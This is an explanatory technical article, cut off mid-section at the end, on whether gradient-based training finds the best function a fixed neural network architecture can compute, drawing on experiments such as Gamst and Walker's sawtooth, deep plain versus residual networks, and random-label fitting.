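# Do gradient-based optimisers find the best function a fixed neural network can compute?

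## What it means to find the best function for a fixed network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as a photograph or text, through layers of simple units to produce a prediction. Training starts with random weights, measures how wrong the predictions are on a collection of examples, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats the measurement and adjustment, often millions of times. Nearly all neural networks in use got their weights this way.

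Each step of gradient-based training depends only on how the error changes near the current weights, so training is not guaranteed to end at the best weights the network could have. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how much this matters. Some think that training routinely misses better functions, some that it finds the ones worth having, and some that any search method would face the same difficulties. They disagree partly because they use the word "best" loosely, and partly because it is easy to overlook whether a best function exists at all.

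### An architecture is a set of functions

A network's architecture consists of its units, the connections between them, and the activation function each unit applies, all of which stay fixed during training. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and one more weight called the bias, and applies the activation function to the sum. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

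Take a network with one input x, a single hidden layer of two ReLU units, and one output:

f(x) = a₁·relu(w₁x + b₁) + a₂·relu(w₂x + b₂) + c

The architecture is the form of this equation, and the weights are the seven numbers a₁, a₂, w₁, w₂, b₁, b₂ and c. Setting w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, a₁ = a₂ = 1 and the rest to zero gives |x|, the absolute value of x. Other settings give other functions, but all are unbroken lines of straight pieces with at most two bends, so training cannot make this network compute a sine wave.

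Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, call the function that a set of weights computes the "realization" of those weights. Training adjusts the weights, but the goal is to find the best function, and many weight settings give the same function. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Doubling w₁ and b₁ while halving a₁ also leaves it unchanged. Petersen and colleagues proved that two networks can compute almost identical functions even though no weights for one function lie close to any weights for the other.

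The set of functions is also not convex, which means that the straight path between two of its members can leave it. For example, the average of two functions from the two-unit network may have four bends, which two units cannot produce. Petersen and colleagues proved that the set is never convex for any fixed architecture with a hidden layer and one of the usual activation functions. Training therefore cannot always move straight from the current function towards the target.

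### The gradient and what the optimiser does with it

Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is, the loss. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient, by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output back to the input. The optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient into a change of weights. In the simplest one, gradient descent, the rule is

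new weight = old weight − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same rule but estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch at a time. Optimisers such as Adam and Muon transform the gradient before they take the step.

People often call the whole training procedure "backpropagation" and then blame backpropagation for things it does not do. Backpropagation computes the slope, correctly up to rounding, and the optimiser uses that slope to choose a step. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of minimising tanh(x), an S-shaped curve, starting from x = 4, where the curve is almost flat and its slope is 0.0013. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves x by 0.00013. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent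 size, so with the same slope and learning rate it moves x by about 0.1.

Sometimes, though, a correct gradient can't lead any optimiser to the best function. *Learning Without Training* (2026) mentions a network meant to approximate |x| that gives a constant output after a poor initialisation. This can happen if the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the two units start as relu(x − 2) and relu(−x − 2). Both units are zero for every input and remain zero under any small change of weights. Their gradients are therefore zero, and training can change only the constant c. It settles at 1/2, the average of |x|, which leaves a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Other values of the same seven weights give an error of zero.

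That stuck network is at a bad local minimum, a weight setting that no small change improves, though a better one exists elsewhere. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest loss the architecture allows. The textbook illustrates both with the curve x·cos(πx) between −1 and 2, where x is the only adjustable number. The curve has a shallow dip near x = −0.27, where its value is −0.18, and a deep one near x = 1.09, where it is −1.05. Gradient descent with small steps ends in the shallow dip if it starts between −1 and 0.27, and in the deep one if it starts further right.

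A saddle point is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The standard example is the origin of x² − y², where the surface rises along x and falls along y. Gradient descent that starts exactly there does not move, but any small displacement along y lets it escape. Pictures with one or two weights are a poor guide to how often either kind of obstacle occurs in networks with millions of weights, and that question needs both experiments and theory.

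### Three sources of error

Suppose that a trained network does worse than one would like. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error into three parts. They distinguish the training loss, which is the average error on the examples used for training, from the population loss, which is the expected error on new examples from the same source. All three parts are gaps in population loss:

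- Approximation error is the gap between the best predictor of any kind and the best function in the architecture's set.
- Estimation error is the gap between the best function in the set and the function in the set with the lowest training loss. It arises because a finite sample of examples is an imperfect stand-in for the source.
- Optimisation error is the gap between the function with the lowest training loss and the function that the optimiser actually returned.

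Whether gradient-based training finds the best function for a fixed network is a question about optimisation error. For a fixed architecture, approximation error is the same for every optimiser, and estimation error would remain even with a perfect optimiser.

The review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, defines optimisation error as a gap in training loss instead. This gap can never be negative, because no function the network can compute has a training loss below the minimum. Bottou and Bousquet's measure can be negative, because an optimiser that stops short of that minimum may return a function that does better on new examples. Anyone who reports an "optimisation gap" should therefore say which loss they used.

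Jiao and colleagues describe a large group of analyses that balance approximation error against estimation error and assume that training finds the exact minimum. The analyses in their review that account for the optimiser rely on a special architecture, made of many small subnetworks side by side, and on a version of gradient descent that keeps the weights within set limits. These analyses also compare the trained network with an explicitly constructed one, so they do not need to locate the minimum.

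### Four things "best" can mean

Even when the question is only about optimisation, people use "best function" in at least four senses:

- the function with the lowest training loss;
- the function with the lowest population loss;
- the function with the lowest loss that a given budget of computation can reach;
- the intended rule, meaning the function that the designer of the task had in mind.

An example shows how these meanings of "best" differ. Suppose someone trains a network to add using 3,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and gives it enough inputs to accept three-digit numbers. A network that memorises the 3,000 answers and outputs zero otherwise has the lowest possible training loss but a very high population loss. A network that stores all 10,000 answers also has the lowest population loss, yet it may get 120 + 45 wrong. Only a network that carries out addition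 computes the intended rule. If training takes a hundred times more steps to reach addition than to reach the stored table, someone who can afford only a few steps will stop before the network learns to add.

The first two senses can differ even without gross memorisation. Dive into Deep Learning takes the curve x·cos(πx) as the population loss and adds a small ripple to represent the noise from a finite sample. The ripple moves the lowest point from about 1.1 to about 1.0. A perfect optimiser would find this new minimum and so do slightly worse on new data. Researchers also disagree about how often a lower loss gives a function that people would prefer.

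The budget sense comes from Bottou and Bousquet. In what they call small-scale learning, the number of examples is the limit, so the optimiser can run until the optimisation error is negligible. In large-scale learning, the limit is computing time, and it can be better to accept a larger optimisation error and use the time saved to process more examples. The time full gradient descent needs to reach a given accuracy grows with the number of training examples, whereas the leading term of the time SGD needs does not depend on that number. They conclude that stochastic methods give the best performance on new data "despite being the worst optimization algorithms". Their analysis covers only convex losses, which have a single minimum, so it does not address whether an optimiser gets stuck.

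### Why there may be no best function

Ordinary talk about the best function takes for granted that there is one. Let the target be a step, which is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, on the interval from −1 to 1. The two-unit network from before can compute

relu(nx) − relu(nx − 1)

for any number n. This function is 0 up to x = 0, climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 1/n, and stays at 1. It differs from the step only on the ramp, where the squared error at x is (1 − nx)². Integrating that from 0 to 1/n gives a total of 1/(3n), which is 0.033 at n = 10 and 0.00033 at n = 1000. Centring the ramp on zero brings the error down to 1/(12n), but no finite n brings it to zero, because a ReLU network always computes an unbroken line and a step has a jump in it. Whatever the weights, larger ones do better. The lowest loss is a limit that no member of the set attains.

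Suppose we run gradient descent here with n as the only adjustable number. The slope of the loss is −1/(3n²), so the steps shrink rapidly as n grows, and n increases only as the cube root of the number of steps. At a learning rate of 1, starting from n = 10, a million steps bring n to about 100 and the loss to 0.0033. Reaching n = 1000 takes about a billion steps. Someone watching the loss curve at a million steps would probably conclude that training had converged, although there is no minimum of any kind nearby. *Learning Without Training* calls this false stabilization.

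Petersen and colleagues proved the general version, also using functions that approach a step. For any fixed architecture with a hidden layer, under mild conditions that all the usual activation functions meet, the set of computable functions is not closed when squared error (or a similar average) measures distance. This means that a sequence of functions in the set can converge to a function outside it. When a target has no best approximation in the set, any sequence of networks whose loss approaches the lower limit must have weights that grow without bound. *On the existence of minimizers in shallow residual ReLU neural network optimization* (2023) gives a case with no best approximation at any width, for networks that also have a direct linear path from input to output.

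The possible lack of a best function is less worrying than it first seems. Petersen and colleagues showed that a best function exists if the weights must stay below some fixed size. Real computers store weights with a limited range, so they always have a best setting, though it may depend on the range. The step is also a rather special target. Dereich and Kassing (2023), in *On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation*, proved that a best ReLU network with one hidden layer does exist when the target is continuous and the inputs are spread over a bounded convex region. Even the step example has a best function when the training data are finite, because the training loss is exactly zero once the ramp is narrower than the gap between zero and the smallest positive training input.

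Even with finite data, a best function may not exist. Lim, Michałek and Qi (2019), in *Best k-layer neural network approximations*, give a ReLU network with 12 weights and a training set of six examples for which the training loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. They proved that for networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which have smooth S-shaped activation functions, such failures occur for a whole region of possible target values. They could not prove the same for ReLU. Networks with more units than training examples can often fit every example exactly, in which case a global minimum exists.

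Whether a network can compute the limits of its functions also depends on its depth. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, explain the step example as a collapse of two units, whose bends move together while the weights grow. A stricter measure of error that also counts errors in the slope rules this out, because the ramp has slope n over a width of 1/n, so its total squared slope grows with n. Martinet and Bungert proved that under measures of this kind, ReLU networks with one hidden layer can compute the limits of their functions. For networks with two hidden layers, of four and six units, they found a counterexample even when the distance between two functions is their largest difference at any point. Petersen and colleagues had conjectured that under that distance, ReLU networks of any depth could compute the limits of their functions.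 The limit in the counterexample has no jump, and a larger ReLU network can compute it, but the fixed architecture cannot.

### What evidence of a shortfall must show

It may be impossible for anyone to find the best function a network can compute, so it is more useful to compare the function that training found with a specific better one. To show convincingly that training falls short, one must show that the network can represent the better function, that training does not find it, and that data, training budget and tuning do not explain the failure.

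A function is representable here if the same architecture, at the same size, can compute it with weights a computer can store. Universal approximation theorems, under which a big enough network can approximate any continuous function, do not help because they let the network grow. Much of the sharper theory is only slightly more helpful. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) points out that most estimates in the literature only establish that a good model exists, and that for ReLU networks the estimates differ drastically depending on whether the proof constructs the network. The cleanest evidence that a function is representable is a set of weights that someone has written down for it, or the fact that another network of the same architecture generated it.

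To show that training missed a better function, one has to compare the losses or behaviour of the two functions on the same examples. The distance between two networks' weights is not evidence, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. A single failed run is weak evidence when the starting weights are random.

The remaining condition causes most of the difficulty. If the two functions have the same training loss, the problem is one of estimation rather than optimisation, because the examples don't single out the better function. If the loss is still falling slowly, as in the step example, the training budget may be too small. If another learning rate, initialisation or optimiser finds the better function, the failure reveals something about the settings of one run but little about gradient-based training in general. The stuck |x| network passes the first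 two of these tests but fails the third, because its gradient is no longer zero if its units start where they respond to some of the inputs.

Showing that training has found the best function is harder still, except when squared error on the training data reaches zero. Squared error cannot be negative, so the network has then found a global minimum of that loss. Nobody knows the lowest loss a language model's architecture allows, and a failure to find a better function may only mean that the search missed it.

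## The case that training misses better functions

The argument that training falls short starts from cases in which somebody already knows a better function. In outline it goes like this:

1. Some weights for the architecture compute a better function than the one training finds.
2. Optimisers that start from random weights do not reach those weights, even with ample data, many steps and many restarts.
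3. Trained networks therefore understate what their architectures can do.

The better weights may come from a person, a program, another training run or a language model. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), a language model wrote game-playing weights that generalised better than weights trained in the same network. Only experiments can show that optimisers miss such weights, and extending that conclusion to networks in everyday use requires assuming that they resemble the networks in the experiments. Most of the dispute is about that assumption.

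Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser changes an architecture's "effective expressivity", meaning which of its functions a network can actually learn. Choosing between architectures only by what each can compute may therefore lead to a bad choice. In one example, they trained a small network on three versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one after another, with the pixels rearranged differently in each version. They compared SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how a change in one weight affects the gradient of another, starting from the same weights each time. Shampoo gave the best average result on the three versions because the network forgot less of the earlier ones.

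This is good evidence that one architecture can learn different functions under different optimisers. It is weaker evidence that training misses better functions, because the network never trained on all three versions at once, so no optimiser was minimising the loss used in the final comparison. Pascanu and colleagues also accept that standard training finds good solutions in large enough networks, and that the old worry about gradient methods getting stuck was misplaced.

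*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) raises a related criticism of networks whose outputs are already right. It compares networks found by an open-ended search with networks that SGD trained to give the same output, and reports that they differ sharply internally. These differences may affect later learning, but two networks with the same output compute the same function, so neither is better in any of the senses that matter here.

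### A sawtooth that training never finds

In *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, Gamst and Walker (2017) constructed a function that a network could certainly compute but would not learn. They built the network first and used its output as the target.

Their network has one input, one output and five hidden layers of five ReLU units. That makes 136 weights: 10 going into the first hidden layer, 30 into each of the next four, and 6 into the output. In each layer, two of the five units help to produce a sawtooth wave, which they can do by folding the input again and again. The function

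2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, which makes one tooth. If a second pair of units applies the same function to that result, the output has two teeth, and each further layer doubles the number. Five layers give 32 straight pieces. The other three units in each layer produce a simple curve with a few bends, and the output unit adds the curve to the sawtooth.

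Gamst and Walker then trained networks of the same size to reproduce this output. The trained networks had all the usual connections between layers, so nothing forced them to keep the two blocks of units separate. The 320 training points were every bend in the target and nine points on each straight piece. Adding more data made no difference once there were two or three points per piece. Each step used the whole training set, so the gradient had no sampling noise.

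The experiment covered 320,000 networks, each trained for 50,000 steps. Half used gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and half used Adadelta, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The loss usually stopped improving after a few hundred steps. Nearly all the networks learned the simple curve and ignored the sawtooth, with a mean squared error of about 0.0045. Missing a regular sawtooth of height h altogether gives an error of h²/12, so 0.0045 corresponds to teeth about 0.23 high. Adadelta did somewhat better than gradient descent, but none of its 160,000 runs reached the perfect fit, so the chance of success per run is very probably below 1 in 50,000.

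Training did not find the perfect weights, even though reordering the units gives up to 25 billion equivalent copies of them and rescaling gives infinitely many more.

In one of several further tests to find out why, Gamst and Walker looked for low-loss routes from the weights that training had found to the perfect weights. They used the nudged elastic band method, which places a chain of intermediate weight settings between the two ends and moves each one downhill while keeping the chain evenly spaced. The loss was flat and slightly bumpy for most of the way. It dropped sharply only near the perfect weights, and the sawtooth appeared in the network's output only there. The routes also twisted a lot near the end, and the valleys were so curved that a straight line between neighbouring points on a route passed through much higher loss.

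An optimiser on the flat part therefore gets almost no information about where the drop is. Gamst and Walker warn that a plot of the loss along a single route makes the drop look easier to find than it is. Most of the trained networks were at a distance of about 10 from the perfect weights, after adjustment for reordering and rescaling. In 136 dimensions, the shell between distances 9.5 and 10.5 has nearly 10¹³⁹ times the volume of the ball within distance 1.

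In another test, they added random noise with a total size between 0 and 2 to the perfect weights and retrained for 20,000 steps, repeating this 4,096 times. Gradient descent could return to the perfect fit after small disturbances, but did so less often as the noise grew. Adadelta never returned exactly. Gamst and Walker suggest that it keeps making small random movements and so rarely stops exactly at a minimum, which makes its result a poor measure of how wide the region around the perfect weights is. The largest disturbance was only a fifth of the typical distance from the perfect weights to those of a trained network.

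They also checked whether the trained networks were at true local minima by computing how the loss curves in every direction. It curved upwards in all 136 directions, though only very slightly in most. The tiny values are not decisive, because rescaling the 25 hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so at least 25 directions should be almost perfectly flat. The lack of improvement after tens of thousands of further gradient steps is better evidence that these networks were stuck.

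This experiment meets the conditions for convincing evidence of a shortfall better than most. The network has known weights with a loss of zero, but training on the same examples reached only 0.0045, and neither more data nor more steps helped. The main weakness is that Gamst and Walker tried only two optimisers, so another method might still succeed.

They regard the failure as useful because high-frequency wiggles in real data are often noise, and a network that smooths them away may do better on new examples. In their example, though, the sawtooth is part of the target, so the smoothed function has higher training loss and population loss.

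### Deeper networks that train worse

The sawtooth is an artificial target, but *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) also reports a shortfall on photographs.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" compares shallower and deeper "plain" convolutional networks, in which each layer receives input only from the layer before it. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training. Its validation error was also higher, at 28.54% against 27.94%.

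If training found the best function, the 56-layer network would not have a higher training error than the 20-layer one, because the deeper network can copy the shallower one. Twenty of its layers can use the trained weights of the 20-layer network, and the other 36 can pass their input through unchanged. A ReLU layer can do this because the signals from an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, and relu(x) = x when x is not negative. Each unit needs a weight of 1 from its counterpart in the layer before and weights of 0 from the rest. He and colleagues' networks also rescale their signals with batch normalisation, but its adjustable weights can undo the rescaling. The 56-layer network can therefore match the 20-layer network's training error, and probably do better.

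The argument is strong because it does not require anyone to know the best function. The deeper network can compute the same function as the shallower one, yet it ends up with a higher training error. Overfitting cannot be the cause, since it would lower the training error. He and colleagues also thought it unlikely that the cause was vanishing gradients, which shrink towards zero as backpropagation passes through many layers. Batch normalisation kept the signals from dying out, and the gradients had healthy sizes. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the gap either.

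"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" conjectures that very deep plain networks improve extremely slowly, and says the optimisers might only be unable to find the better solution "in feasible time". It does not show that the deep networks were at bad local minima, so the argument establishes a shortfall at the training budgets tried, but not a permanent one.

### Why the remedy changed the architecture

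He and colleagues solved the problem with residual connections, also called skip connections. If x is the input to a group of layers and F(x) is what those layers compute, the group's output becomes

y = F(x) + x

In a plain network, layers that should leave their input unchanged must learn a particular pattern of ones and zeros. In a residual network, they only need to shrink their weights towards zero, since the skip connection already carries their input forward. On ImageNet, the 34-layer residual network had an error of 25.03%, against 28.54% for the plain network with the same number of weights. It also beat the 18-layer residual network, so depth helped again. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1%.

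Residual networks were still trained with SGD, but their skip connections change the function that the same weights compute. Their success therefore does not prove that a plain network of the same size could have done as well, because a plain network may need extra units to carry the input x alongside F(x).

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compares plain networks with simplified residual networks that can be rewritten as plain networks of the same size without changing their output. After a fixed number of passes through the data, the 32-layer plain networks had an average training loss of 0.13, while the residual networks had 0.055. At 44 layers the losses were 0.46 and 0.083. Better weights therefore exist for the plain networks, but direct training did not find them in that time. The 44-layer plain networks also needed a learning rate ten times smaller,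 which may account for some of the difference.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did something similar on ImageNet in *RepVGG*. During training, each layer in their network adds up the output of a 3×3-pixel filter, the output of a single-pixel filter and usually the unchanged input. Once training ends, all three are linear operations, so they can be combined into one 3×3 filter, which leaves a plain network. Ding and colleagues trained the same final architecture with and without the two extra branches (the single-pixel filter and the unchanged input) for the same number of passes through the data. It reached 75.14% accuracy with both branches and 72.39% with neither.

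Gradient descent found both sets of weights, so the shortfall comes from training the plain network directly. The starting point seems to matter. Ding and colleagues also tried a simpler method, adding the identity to every filter, which amounts to starting each filter near the identity and changing weight decay to pull it towards the identity instead of zero. Accuracy rose to 73.51%. These figures measure accuracy on new images, not training loss, so some of the gain may come from better generalisation.

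The same pattern appears in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports that a standard transformer without skip connections is untrainable and that its training loss stays stuck at around 7.5. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the network gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 1,800. The paper's remedy was to change the attention mechanism, which again altered the architecture.

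Three years later, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, trained a 24-layer transformer without skip connections to perform nearly as well as an ordinary one. They used carefully chosen starting weights, an optimiser from the same family as Shampoo, and a depth-dependent adjustment to attention. An earlier method had worked poorly beyond 12 layers. Their result supports the claim that previous training understated what these networks could do, and it shows that a failure to reach good weights can depend on the optimiser and starting weights used.

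### Did the authors just pick a hard function?

Gamst and Walker designed the sawtooth to be hard, but they could have made it much harder. They call their main example "very gentle". Using all five units in each layer for the sawtooth would give a function with 3,125 peaks and valleys. They also built a version that uses three units per layer, and all 256 networks they trained on it with Adadelta again left out the wiggles.

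The difficulty extends beyond Gamst and Walker's construction. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, networks learn the slowly varying parts of a function much sooner than the rapidly varying parts. In one example, a network fitted the slow part after 50 passes through the data and the whole function after about 22,000. This helps explain why Gamst and Walker's networks settled on a smoothed curve. But the result describes slow learning, and their networks did not learn the sawtooth even in 50,000 passes.

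*Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (2023) studies families of high-frequency waves. In an experiment with a three-layer ReLU network, the plotted losses approach 1/12. A network gets that loss if it always outputs the average of a wave whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it has learned nothing about the wave. The paper's theorem states that a method relying on approximate gradients needs substantially more than about A^(1/6) steps to tell the waves apart, where A measures the size of the family. When A is a million, this bound is only about ten steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the theorem alone does not explain why long training runs fail.

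Here, too, researchers have often responded by changing the architecture. *Fourier Multi-Component and Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) notes that good approximation power does not guarantee effective learning. It proposes networks with a different layer structure and sine-based activation functions. The loss of these networks varies more simply when plotted against two weights at a time.

The sawtooth is therefore one of a large class of hard functions, but this doesn't show that the functions people want are in that class. Gamst and Walker point out that networks with random or trained weights tend to compute smooth functions, which a second network should learn fairly easily. Their point doesn't cover targets deliberately built to be jagged. The objection therefore weakens any argument that goes straight from the sawtooth to everyday tasks. It weakens the evidence from deep plain networks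 much less, because nobody designed CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to be hard for gradient descent.

### Can a larger network learn it?

Gamst and Walker found that a larger network can learn their sawtooth. A larger network can compute everything a smaller one can, and its extra weights give training new directions to move in, so a local minimum of the small network may become a saddle point of the large one. Their first attempt with Adadelta and a larger network fit the sawtooth almost perfectly. This network had ten layers of ten units according to the paper's text, or fifteen layers of fifteen according to the figure caption, which means 1,021 or 3,406 weights, compared with 136 in the original.

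This is a good answer for someone who can choose the size of the network. But it doesn't support the claim that training finds the best function for a fixed architecture, because 136 weights were enough and training needed several times as many.

A larger network does not always help either. When He and colleagues added layers to their plain networks, the training error went up. Adding width can also leave bad local minima in place, as Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved with the help of AI and computer-checked proofs in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*. Their target is the output of a tiny network with two inputs and three ReLU units. A network trained to match that output has a bad local minimum at every width from three units upwards.

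Adding a skip connection that carries a learned linear function of the input straight to the output removes these minima. The reason lies in the identity

relu(z) = |z|/2 + z/2

which splits every ReLU unit into a symmetric part and a linear part. Write each unit in the learning network as a strength sᵢ and a direction wᵢ, and each unit in the target as tₖ and vₖ. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the loss is then

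loss = symmetric part + (1/8)·‖Σ sᵢwᵢ − Σ tₖvₖ‖²

Without the skip connection, the same weights have to fit both terms, and a change that improves one may worsen the other. With it, the linear function absorbs any mismatch in the second term, and only the symmetric part remains. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that there are then no bad minima among weight settings where the learning network's output weights are not negative, provided that this network is at least as wide as the target, the target's output weights are positive and its directions lie in a plane. The theorem describes which minima exist, not how likely training from random weights is to end in one of them.

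### From small failures to a limit on scaling

Some people go much further and see the shortfall as a systemic limit on how far AI can progress by training ever larger networks. They compare gradient descent to biological evolution, which also improves in small steps from its current position and cannot go back to redesign a poor solution. On this view, learning-rate schedules, normalisation and skip connections are patches for gradient descent's inability to search globally. They argue that as networks grow, the patches require more resources and additional computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements.

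Part of this case is well supported. Gradient descent uses only local information, and experiments with deep plain networks show that skip connections and starting weights can decide whether a network trains well. The claim that the problem gets worse with size is much weaker. Gamst and Walker saw the problem nearly disappear in a larger network. He and colleagues' plain networks did get worse with depth, but a small change of architecture reversed the trend. Diminishing returns aren't good evidence for the claim either, because approximation error and estimation error would become harder to reduce as networks and datasets grow even with a perfect optimiser.

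Large models keep improving as they grow. Those who believe in a systemic limit reply that this shows only that the present method is good enough, not that it is efficient. That may be true, but to show that the method is inefficient, they would need another way of searching the same architecture that reaches a lower loss with the same amount of computation.

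## The case that training finds the functions worth having

Defenders of gradient-based training argue that it misses little of value, even if it doesn't find the best function a network can compute. It already brings the training loss of large networks close to zero, so a better optimiser could reduce the loss only slightly. And when another method does reach a lower training loss, the function it finds often does worse on new examples. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and how convincing it is depends on what "best" means.

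### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave networks a task with nothing to learn. They took CIFAR-10 and replaced the label of every training image with a random one of the ten classes, so that a frog might count as a truck. A network can only get such labels right by memorising them. The networks did so under the same training settings as before:

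| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

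Guessing gives a test accuracy of 10%. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes, again without retuning. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

The small Inception network fitted every training label in either set, so it reached a global minimum of the training error, the share of training images that a network gets wrong. Training minimises a different measure, the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss never quite reaches zero. Once every label is right, scaling up the weights makes the network more confident and lowers the loss a little further, without end, so this is another case in which no best function exists.

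Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. One way is to choose a direction a along which all the examples have different positions a·x, and to number the examples in that order. Hidden unit j computes relu(a·x − bⱼ), with its bend bⱼ just below the position of example j, so it is zero on all earlier examples. Setting the output weights in order then fits each example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. The direction has d numbers, and there are n bends and n output weights. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, the total is 103,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as in the smallest network in the table.

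This is good evidence that training can get close to the lowest possible error on the training data, but only for networks with many more weights than they need. Gamst and Walker's 136-weight network had no such surplus. Extra weights are also not enough on their own, since the deep plain networks of He and colleagues had a higher training error than shallower ones. The result does not extend to language models, whose training loss stays well above zero because the preceding text rarely determines the next word.

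The same experiment shows that a low training error is weak evidence that a function is good. Suppose someone trained the small Inception network on the 50,000 training images with their true labels and on the 10,000 test images with wrong ones. A network that can memorise 50,000 random labels could very probably fit this mixture too, and it would then have perfect training accuracy but get every test image wrong. Ordinary training on the same 50,000 images gives 85.75% accuracy on the test images, so something other than the training error must be steering the network towards good functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network limited to simple functions, as in the classical explanation, should have failed to fit the random labels.

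### A straight line from start to finish

Two years earlier, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, had asked whether training meets obstacles on its way down. They took the weights of a network before training, θ₀, and after it, θ₁, and computed the training loss along the straight line between them:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α running from 0 to 1

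"Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems" measured the loss along the straight line from a network's initial parameters to its trained ones. SGD does not follow this line, but if the landscape were full of pits and ridges, one would expect the line to cross some of them. For the networks trained on MNIST, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line in a nearly convex curve, and a check of 200 points found no smaller bumps. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 had a single low barrier near the start. One model that learned to generate images had a poor local minimum on the line, but SGD had passed well to the side of it.

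Goodfellow and colleagues reproduced the usual shape of the loss curve with a model that has only two weights, y = w₁w₂x, and has to output 1 when x = 1. Its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) both weights equal α, so the loss is (α² − 1)². That is 1 at the start, 0.98 at α = 0.1, 0.56 at α = 0.5 and 0 at the end. The loss falls along the whole line, but slowly at first because the origin is a saddle point. They concluded that SGD succeeds on many tasks because those tasks are relatively easy to optimise.

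This test uses the weights that training found as its end point, so it can't detect better weights elsewhere. The stuck |x| network passes it. Only the network's constant c changes during training, so the loss along the line is part of a smooth parabola, even though the end point is a bad local minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues recognised a related problem. They had picked only networks that perform very well, and people may have arrived at those networks by discarding the ones SGD could not train.

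The result has not held up on larger networks. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) confirms it on MNIST but reports that in modern, larger settings the loss stays high until close to the end of the line, much as it did on the routes to Gamst and Walker's sawtooth. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the data, the starting weights and the optimiser, and found that the shape of the loss along the line does not indicate how test accuracy changes. Theorems on very wide networks, and low-loss paths between separately trained networks like those in *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected* (2025), now better support the idea that large networks have few obstacles.

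### When a lower training loss gives a worse function

In February 2026, two researchers at Rutgers University compared SGD with a method that is better at minimising the training loss. They used four small architectures on MNIST, each with tens of thousands of weights: a fully connected network, the convolutional network LeNet, an autoencoder (which compresses an image and then reconstructs it) and an LSTM (which processes its input piece by piece while keeping a memory).

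The competing optimiser was L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the loss from how the gradient changed over recent steps. It takes long steps where the curvature is low and short ones where it is high. If the loss is kw²/2, for example, the gradient is kw and the curvature is k, so dividing the gradient by the curvature gives a step that lands exactly on the minimum, whatever k is. L-BFGS used the whole training set for each step, while SGD used 64 images.

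For each architecture, the researchers started each method from 75 random settings of the weights and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. From each of these runs, they saved the weights with the lowest training loss and the weights with the lowest test loss. Using the second set is a form of early stopping, which ends a run before it overfits.

- On training loss, the quasi-Newton method reached considerably lower averages than SGD in all four architectures.
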